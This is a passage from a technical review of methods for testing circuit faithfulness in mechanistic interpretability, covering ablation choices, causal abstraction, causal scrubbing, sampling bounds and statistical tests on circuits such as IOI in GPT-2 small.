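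A second case study used a circuit with which a small attention-only model fills in argument names in docstrings, the documentation of Python functions. The original test had replaced the values of nodes with resampled ones. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, and got much better scores with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions lowered the scores considerably, which suggested that important computation happens at other positions. The circuit's discoverers could have trusted it much more or much less, depending on which test they ran.

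The third circuit, in the model Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When mean ablation removes everything, the model's accuracy is roughly 33%, the same as guessing. With resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the replacement activations push the model towards a wrong answer. This does not refute the hypothesis of the circuit's discoverers, who wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not the full circuit.

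Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only each token's position. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because the position is the same in every prompt, so the circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit needs the edge. Three automated search methods appeared to make mistakes when the team compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when the team used the resample-ablation circuit instead, which matched the kind of ablation used in the searches.

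The IOI circuit still recovers 87% under the test that Wang and colleagues described, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But this score does not show that the circuit is 87% faithful regardless of the test, and researchers cannot use such scores to compare circuits they tested in different ways. The locations of the important components seem more stable than the scores. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, changing the corruption or the output measure changed which heads stood out, but every head they detected was already in the published IOI circuit.

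### Choosing a replacement value

A small example shows how the replacement values differ. Suppose a head's output h is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and later neurons compute max(0, h) + max(0, −h). The result is always 1, so the variation in h doesn't affect the output.

| Replacement | New value of h | Output | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Large |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | Large |
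| Resample | +1 or −1 | 1 | None |
| Optimal | +1 or −1 | 1 | None |

Zero and mean ablation both show an effect because h is never 0 in normal use. Conmy and colleagues report that the developers of causal scrubbing, a method for testing claims about the roles of components, object to both kinds of ablation for this reason.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, so it needs no reference prompts. It also removes any contribution that is the same on every prompt, so a faithful circuit must include the mechanisms that supply such contributions when the task needs them. But zero ablation can disrupt later components that rely on the usual output, even if the ablated component is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components were needed to maintain performance with zero ablation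 than with mean ablation.

Mean ablation is less disruptive, and it is deterministic once the reference prompts are fixed. But it preserves whatever those prompts have in common, which can hide the fact that the circuit is missing a part.

Resample ablation uses values that occur in practice, at least for each component separately, but these values carry information about another prompt. In the sports example, this information supported a wrong answer. The score also depends on which prompt the researcher draws, so a reliable estimate needs several draws.

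*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with a constant fitted to keep the model's performance as high as possible. Zero and the mean are also constants, so the fitted constant does at least as well as either on the prompts used for fitting. A drop in performance is then better evidence that the component carried useful information about the input, since no constant could have avoided it. The method needs an extra optimisation, and the fitted constant can replace something the circuit should compute. In the earlier example, the model outputs u · v, and v = 1 whenever a name is repeated. If v is replaced with a constant fitted to reproduce the model's output on IOI prompts, that constant is 1, so the circuit would again get a perfect score without the part that detects repetition.

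### Activations that never normally occur

Even resampled values can put the model into a state that no prompt produces. Suppose neurons p and q always have the same value, and a later neuron computes max(0, p − q), which is therefore always 0. If a researcher patches p from 0 to 1 and leaves q at 0, the later neuron outputs 1. If that output raises the right answer's logit, the patch will appear to confirm that p produces the answer, although the model never uses this route.

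Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless divergence, which later computation ignores, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways like the one from p. Whether a divergence is harmful can depend on the claim a researcher wants to support. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the two are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

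*reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score other models' answers, measures how far each patched activation lies from the component's usual range. If an unusual activation changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, the program labels it pernicious, and otherwise harmless. It then reports the share of components without a pernicious patch as a reliability score and flags results below 0.7. The distance is useful as a warning, but the size of the effect cannot identify a hidden pathway, because a component that really is important would also have a large effect.

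The clearest evidence that unusual activations can mislead comes from corrupting prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping names. Under noise, one of the Duplicate Token heads appeared to make GPT-2 small worse at IOI, although it helps on normal prompts. The noise had largely removed the head's usual attention to the first mention of the name. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping one subject for another. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because both prompts are then ordinary inputs. This keeps the corrupted run within the model's normal range, although a patched run can still mix activations that never occur together.

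### Testing a circuit in several ways

No single test is conclusive, so researchers increasingly combine several. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library with thirteen methods for finding circuits and six kinds of diagnostics for evaluating them. They note that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of two methods. For example, one method's circuit might score 0.9 under mean ablation and 0.5 under resample ablation, while another's scores 0.8 and 0.7, so each is better on one test. Reporting both scores shows the reader that the ranking depends on the test.

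*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effects carry over to new examples. It also recommends control experiments that patch unrelated activations.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) followed much of this advice in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the letters B and C and measured how the numbers of each letter changed the model's preference between two answer words. They scored sets of heads by how much of this effect zero ablation removed and how well patching in averages from the opposite condition reproduced it. When all the Bs came first, ablating one head removed 91% of the effect and patching it reproduced 97%. When all the Cs came first, ablating twelve heads removed only 66% and patching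 them reproduced only 76%. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed between 2% and 7%.

Selecting heads by each score gives different heads. In three of the four letter orders, choosing heads by both scores instead of by removal alone raised the reproduction score by 8 to 11 percentage points but lowered the removal score by 2 to 5 points. Li and colleagues also took eight heads chosen using only letter sequences and tested them on questions about written reports. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. This is good evidence that the heads affect a task other than the one used to select them, but it does not show that they can do the task alone, because the rest of the model was still running.

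The same caution applies to some scores that researchers call faithfulness. Naganna and colleagues mean-ablated only the late MLP neurons outside their arithmetic circuit, and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. But their baseline, the score that counts as 0, came from ablating all the heads and MLP neurons in the model. Even a circuit with no late neurons could score above 0, since it would keep everything in the earlier layers. To isolate what the chosen neurons contribute, the baseline should ablate all the late MLP neurons and nothing else.

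## Testing what each part of the circuit is said to compute

Ablating a head shows whether a behaviour depends on it, but not what information the head processes, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A claim about a head's role, such as "this head detects the repeated name", needs a more specific test. Researchers usually take activations from one input, insert them while the model runs on another, and compare the result with what should happen if the claim is true.

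### Swapping a value in the algorithm and in the network

The theory of causal abstraction makes this comparison precise. The researcher assigns each variable of an algorithm to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if replacing a variable's value in the algorithm always gives the same output as replacing the corresponding activations in the network.

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, keeps c separately, and then adds the two. The network has three hidden neurons, and the researcher suspects that the third one, L₃, stores S. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

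1. Run the algorithm on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. S is now 9.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite L₃ with its activation on the source input. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis.

Suppose that L₃ actually stores b + c, and another neuron stores a. The network still adds correctly every time, but the swap now gives 1 + 11 = 12. With [4, 5, 8] as the source, however, both mechanisms give 14, so that pair of inputs cannot distinguish them. If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, this happens for 6.7% of all pairs. The network's interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree, would therefore be 6.7%.

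A full check of one variable tests every pair of base and source inputs. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs, which a computer can test quickly, but three 32-bit numbers give 2¹⁹² pairs, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Even a finite list of inputs can take a long time to check, since 100,000 IOI prompts form 10 billion pairs, which would take 58 days at 2,000 runs per second. If the researcher swaps k variables at once, each from its own source, N inputs give Nᵏ⁺¹ combinations. This number is polynomial in N for any fixed k but exponential in k.

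The check is coNP-complete if it requires agreement on all possible binary inputs and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The earlier proof for global claims also applies here if an algorithm that always outputs 0 replaces the circuit. In practice, researchers estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a sample.

### Values spread over several neurons

A network can spread a variable across several neurons. Suppose that the adding network has two neurons, h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, and outputs h₁. The neurons are 9 and −1 on the base input, and 15 and 3 on the source input. If S takes its source value and c keeps its base value, the algorithm predicts an output of 14. Swapping h₁ gives 15 and swapping h₂ leaves the output at 9, so neither neuron stores S. But half their sum is S and half their difference is c. If we change half the sum from 4 to 9 and keep half the difference at 5,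 the neurons become 14 and 4, and the network outputs 14, as predicted.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such distributed variables and describes path patching and causal scrubbing in the same framework. Distributed alignment search is the usual way to find a distributed variable. It uses gradient descent to train a rotation of a layer's activations so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

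### A patch that works by the wrong route

A patch along a chosen direction can activate a hidden pathway, just as patching a single neuron can. Suppose a network has to output x, which is 1 or −1, and has three neurons:

- p = x, but nothing later reads it.
- q = 0 on every input, though the output would respond to it.
- r = x, which is the signal that the network really uses.

The output is r + 2q. On a base input with x = 1, the neurons p, q and r are 1, 0 and 1. The patch replaces the sum p + q with its value on a source input where x = −1, and leaves the difference p − q unchanged. The sum becomes −1 and the difference stays at 1, so p becomes 0 and q becomes −1. The output is then 1 − 2 = −1, which is what a successful swap of x should produce. But r has not changed, and the patch changed the output through q, which is 0 in every normal run.

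Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda (2024) called such cases interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Sutter and colleagues summarise the exchange and note that Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) also stress the dependence on definitions.

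In the example, p + q can control the output, so the patch succeeds if the researcher only wants to steer the network. But the network does not normally carry x along this direction, as a further test shows. The researcher can remove p, the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and repeat the patch. Only q remains, and it is 0 on both inputs, so the effect disappears. This precaution matters in real models too. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activations have no effect on anything later.

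### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues mentioned earlier, that arbitrarily complicated maps can match any algorithm to any network, has five premises:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
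2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

So for any algorithm for the task, there is an invertible map of each layer's activations under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network for all swaps that use values from actual inputs.

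The adding network shows how the proof works. By the second premise, a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can recover a, b and c, add a and b, and write the sum into one coordinate and everything else into the spare coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the coordinates back into activations. By the third premise, it can output activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm now requires. Because the map does the addition, the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

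The second and third premises are the easiest to doubt. The second can fail because a layer of neurons that compute max(0, s) can turn many different inputs into zeros. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, but only if activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in a language model where some tokens can never rank first because the final layer is too narrow, though this seems rare in practice.

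Their experiments suggest that the problem does not depend on the technical conditions. They used an IOI algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and trained invertible neural networks as maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so a perfect score in those models is evidence about the map rather than the model.

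Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance on the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

Sutter and colleagues recommend using only linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. In their August 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that realised a causal variable non-linearly. Some small networks do, including recurrent ones trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A linear test can therefore miss a variable that is present, so failing the test is weaker evidence against a claim about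 a part's role than passing it is evidence for the claim.

Testing on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, accuracy on the test prompts was low. New prompts that used names from training had not revealed this problem. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs.

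### Making every exchange that the hypothesis allows

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that gives one score to a whole hypothesis about a network. The method makes as many swaps as possible in the same run, but only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact, whereas interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the output.

Suppose a model reads three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D combines their results into the answer. A further component, C, also feeds into D but is irrelevant. One run of the algorithm could go like this:

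1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes".
2. Draw another input for which D should also be "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should be "yes" and B "no". Draw an input that agrees about A, such as (4, 1, 9), and one that agrees about B, such as (2, 3, 5).
4. Keep only the number that each component should need, 4 for A and 3 for B, and fill the other places from random inputs. Take C's activation from a random input as well.
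5. Compute D from these activations and compare the model's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is correct, the answer is still "yes", although the model has not read any part of the reference input. A program repeats this many times and calculates the average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The score applies the formula for normalised faithfulness to the loss:

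(baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss),

where the baseline is the loss when the model's output, or the part of the model under study, has no connection to the current input. A score of 100% means that the exchanges did no harm on average.

The recursion visits a component once for every path from it to the output, and the developers confirm that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. They tested small hypotheses, and the largest one for the parenthesis model below combined up to 51 inputs in a run.

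### Balanced parentheses and repeated text

The team first studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It gets 99.99% of random strings right. The team believed that two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that a third checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The model's output depends on whether the string is balanced | 100% |
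| Two heads compare the counts, a third checks the depth | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 93% |
| Corrected roles, plus how the two heads get their information | 88% |
| Corrected roles, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| Corrected roles, plus both explanations | 72% |

Under the hypothesis in the top row, the program can swap only whole outputs, and only between strings with the same correct answer. This hypothesis gets a perfect score because it explains nothing about the model's internals. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses of similar detail. A score of 72% for the most detailed hypothesis may be more informative than 93% for a simpler one.

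But 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The baseline loss is high, at 4.30, because the model is so confident that shuffling its answers greatly increases the loss. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced", the true frequency, would have a loss of 0.573, compared with 1.22 in the last row, and would score 87% on the same scale. The team acknowledged this, but argued that the scrubbed model was still overconfident and expected it to do much better than the constant answer once its probabilities were recalibrated.

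The second study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examined heads that continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared before, an induction head raises the probability of "ley" after "Durs". In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head's query comes from the current token, its keys come from that earlier head, and its values come from the tokens it attends to. The team tested this account in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the team scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

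| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include all first-layer heads, with attention unrelated to the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also run four first-layer heads unchanged | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treat three of the four, for queries, as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

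Testing the three parts separately made the standard account look much better than testing them together. The team preferred the last hypothesis to the one that recovered 91% because the last is more specific about what the heads do. However, the tests mostly show which tokens and heads supply the induction heads' input, and hardly check what the induction heads compute from it.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

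Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. Even an imperfect correlation can hide a mistake. In the parenthesis model, the incomplete account of the two heads scored 88%, which did not reveal that they also check the first character. If no two texts in the data share the property in question, there is nothing to exchange, so the claim goes untested.

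The score is also an average, so errors on different inputs can cancel, as they can in an averaged faithfulness score. The developers chose to compare averages because matching the outputs one by one would also require explaining the model's random errors.

Exchanges can even remove some of the model's error. Suppose the output contains harmful noise e with a variance of 1, and a researcher splits it into two halves, e/2 + e/2, that the hypothesis treats as separate and irrelevant. The program draws the halves from different inputs, so their sum has a variance of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The scrubbed model is now less noisy than the original, which can offset a real mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis. Leaving out components like the Negative Name Movers can also inflate this score.

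The developers also constructed a plainly false hypothesis with an excellent score. A program has to guess the last bit of a number's hash (a scrambled version of the number), which it cannot compute. In half of the rounds, the easy ones, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In the hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Declining to answer scores 0. The program guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round.

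The false hypothesis is that the program outputs the correct bit in hard rounds. If the correct bit is 1, scrubbing replaces the round with one for which the hypothesised output is also 1. Half the time this is an easy round in which the program output 1, so it now gives the right answer to the hard question and earns 10 points. The average rises to about 2.6, but the program is no better at hard rounds than before, because the choice of exchanges supplied the answer. A jump this large would look suspicious, but a smaller one could go unnoticed.

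Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail changes a hypothesis's score most. If a true detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the parenthesis model, for example, one hypothesis about the third head recovered 77% when the program drew all the information at a given position from the same string. Drawing four parts of it from separate strings raised the score to 84%, even though it involved more exchanges, because the separate draws diluted evidence that a string was unbalanced. An adversary could insist on drawing the parts together, which brings the score back to 77%.

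This remedy is incomplete. The method lets researchers rewrite the model's graph in any way that preserves its outputs, and the developers did not know how to combine two hypotheses that rest on incompatible rewrites. An adversary may also miss a problem that exists. The developers suspected that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, so they treated a good score as an argument that later evidence could overturn.

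Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that he was confused about how to interpret the percentages. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and the poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test. Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by what they help people do, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails.

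## What a sample of test inputs can establish

Computing the exact share of inputs on which a circuit and its model agree is #P-hard, but a random sample gives a good estimate in polynomial time. The checker draws n inputs from the distribution in the claim, runs circuit and model on each, and counts how often they agree within the tolerance. Hoeffding's bound, a 1963 theorem about averages of independent draws, limits how misleading this count can be. If p is the true agreement rate and p̂ is the rate in the sample, then

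P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ if n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,500 inputs. Running both GPT-2 small and a circuit on that many short prompts takes about 18 seconds at 2,000 runs per second. If the two agree on 99% of the sample, the checker can be 95% confident that they agree on at least 98% of the distribution.

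In this formula, the number of test inputs needed does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the network, although each run is slower on a larger network. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the sample to only about 38,000 inputs, but narrowing the margin to 0.001 increases it to 1.8 million.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose the circuit fails on a share q of inputs. The chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/q. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a checker needs about 3 million inputs without a failure. Testing that many takes 50 minutes for GPT-2 small. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion inputs and 35 days.

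The ten-token trigger described earlier can be much rarer than that. If every token is equally likely, a prompt starts with the trigger with probability 1/50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, so no feasible sample would include it. If the prompts come from templates that never contain the trigger, even an infinite sample would miss it. A failure rate also describes only inputs drawn at random, but somebody who knows the trigger can use it every time.

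### Three conditions

The test inputs must be drawn independently from the distribution in the claim, and they must not have been used to find the circuit.

Test prompts are often not independent because they come in groups. A researcher can generate 18,500 IOI prompts from 15 templates, but for a claim about sentences of this kind in general, the sample covers only 15 sentence structures. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, accounts for this grouping in its patching experiments. For each type of identity, it asks 20 questions about each of 12 pairs of personas, and its significance tests treat the 240 results as 12 independent observations.

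Stopping early causes a similar problem. A researcher who checks the score after every batch and stops when it looks good has many chances to get a good score by luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error, δ, among all possible stopping points. The share for stopping after n inputs is 6δ/(π²n²), and the shares add up to δ. This widens the margin after 2,000 inputs from 0.030 to 0.070.

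A second kind of bound recovers much of this loss when scores vary little. It is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against a proposed value of the average. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so a checker can reject any value against which the gambler does so. Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations on corrupted IOI prompts. Showing that the 13 heads recover at least 90% of the clean score took 102 samples with the betting bound and 1,875 with the adjusted Hoeffding bound. A set of only three Name Movers also passed, after 110 samples. Restoring clean activations is a lenient test, however precisely its score is measured.

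Both bounds also require scores with a fixed range, which logit differences do not have. Asiaee clips recovery scores to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model by 20% gets the same perfect score as one that matches it exactly.

The third condition matters because a search that compares many circuits on the same inputs will favour those that, by chance, agree with the network more often on these inputs than they do overall. A checker can allow for K candidates by replacing δ with δ/K in the formula. About 520,000 inputs are then enough to estimate the agreement rates of all 2¹⁴⁴ sets of heads in GPT-2 small to within 0.01 simultaneously. Doing the same for all sets of edges takes 113 million. The checker can instead test only the chosen circuit, which takes 18,500 fresh inputs.

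### The worst prompts in a sample

Even when all three conditions hold, a circuit with a good average score can still fail on a group of ordinary prompts. To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and a "greater-than" circuit. The greater-than circuit is a part of GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1673 to 16" with a later year. For each circuit, the study drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts, ran all million combinations with resample ablation, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions.

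In this test, the corrupted IOI prompt could mention a different place and object as well as different names. The team then repeated the test with a million matched pairs, in which only the names differed, and matched the pairs for the other two tasks similarly.

| Circuit | Corrupted prompts | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
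| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of 0.015%.

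With unmatched prompts, the IOI circuit does badly on average, not just in rare cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this test is fair, even though nobody had found or tested the circuit with such replacements. They reason that the proposed mechanism only handles names, so changing the place or the object should not matter.

The matched test avoids the objection, and the circuit still fails on harmless prompts. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model predicts "Stephen" as the next word, but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. Prompts about kisses and necklaces are especially common among the worst cases, so the team suspects that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is only a guess, since the prompts mention just eight different objects and some of the worst cases involve a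 basketball.

The greater-than circuit holds up much better. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, its most probable answer was the same as the model's.

The largest divergence in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum, but a sample can give an upper limit on a percentile. To bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, a checker can draw 1,049 independent pairs, sort the divergences, and take the 1,044th smallest. This sample size comes from an exact binomial calculation, whereas Hoeffding's bound would require 59,915 pairs for the same guarantee. The million unmatched combinations are not independent, because each prompt appears in a thousand of them. The team therefore suggests counting them as 1,000 draws, which lowers the confidence to about 93%.

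### Other versions of the same task

A sample supports a claim only about the distribution it came from, but researchers usually describe their results more broadly, as about "the IOI task" or "addition". In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on others. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (remembering which object is in which box). For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others.

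A circuit transfers to a second variant if it scores about as well there as the circuit found on that variant, allowing for sampling noise. Across three models, the team compared 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

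Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A test set of 200 prompts is small enough that even an agreement rate would have a margin of error of almost 0.1, but it can still detect a drop this large.

Mixing variants in the data can produce a circuit that passes on all of them, but that circuit may combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks, addition and entity binding. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition.

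Some changes of inputs matter less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, found with common or rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits contain different edges, but the edges specific to one band of token frequency also help on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This agrees with Rai and colleagues' finding that repeated sequences were the only task on which every circuit transferred in both directions. A researcher can't assume that a circuit will or won't transfer, but can test it with only a few hundred more prompts.

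### Six circuits under statistical tests

Even a precise faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues therefore designed hypothesis tests and applied them to six circuits. Two are from small transformers that the program Tracr compiled from known code, so their correct circuits are known. The other four are the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits and an induction circuit from a two-layer model.

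Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence. On each prompt, either the circuit or the model gets the higher score. If they are equally good, each should win about half the time. The team allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence. If the circuit does all the work, the model's score with the circuit ablated should be unrelated to its normal score. The team measured how strongly the two scores depend on each other, then shuffled the scores among prompts to see how much dependence arises by chance.
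- Minimality. Removing a useful edge should change the circuit's score by more than removing a useless one. To get useless edges for comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges each time. A circuit fails if the data show that one of its own edges has a larger effect than fewer than 90% of these.

| Circuit | Circuit beats model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
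|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% of inputs | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper reports contradictory minimality results for the docstring circuit. The main text lists the circuit as passing, but an appendix states that only the induction and compiled circuits pass and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the comparison edges.

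The equivalence test does not measure the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes. The failures in the table therefore show that the circuits usually score lower than their models, but not by how much.

A circuit passes each of these three tests unless the data provide evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The induction dataset has only 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit's pass on the independence test is weaker evidence than the other circuits' failures.

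The team also removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit could lose about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit about a fifth, with little or no loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell during the removals, as expected of a circuit that contains Negative Name Movers.

Two further tests compare the circuit with random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output until they reach a chosen size. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if the data show that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and 95% confidence, it must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30%.

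The partial necessity test checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the circuit's complement, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

With resample ablation, removing all of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit, which casts doubt on this last test. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

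### Are random circuits too easy to beat?

Most random circuits lack edges that the behaviour needs, so beating them may be weak evidence for a candidate. Suppose a behaviour needs 20 particular edges, and a random circuit keeps each of the model's edges with probability 0.9. It keeps all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Any candidate that contains the 20 edges will beat most of the other 88%, even if it also contains thousands of useless edges. If the behaviour needs 50 edges, only about 0.5% of random circuits keep them all.

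Shi and colleagues describe comparing a candidate circuit with random circuits of equal size as an easy but important check, which rules out that the candidate is just a typical random subgraph. They also make a more demanding comparison. If the candidate is exactly the part of the model that matters, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it contains the whole candidate. They calculated how often random circuits of each size match the candidate's faithfulness and how often they contain it. By this standard, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two had done about equally well in the sufficiency test.

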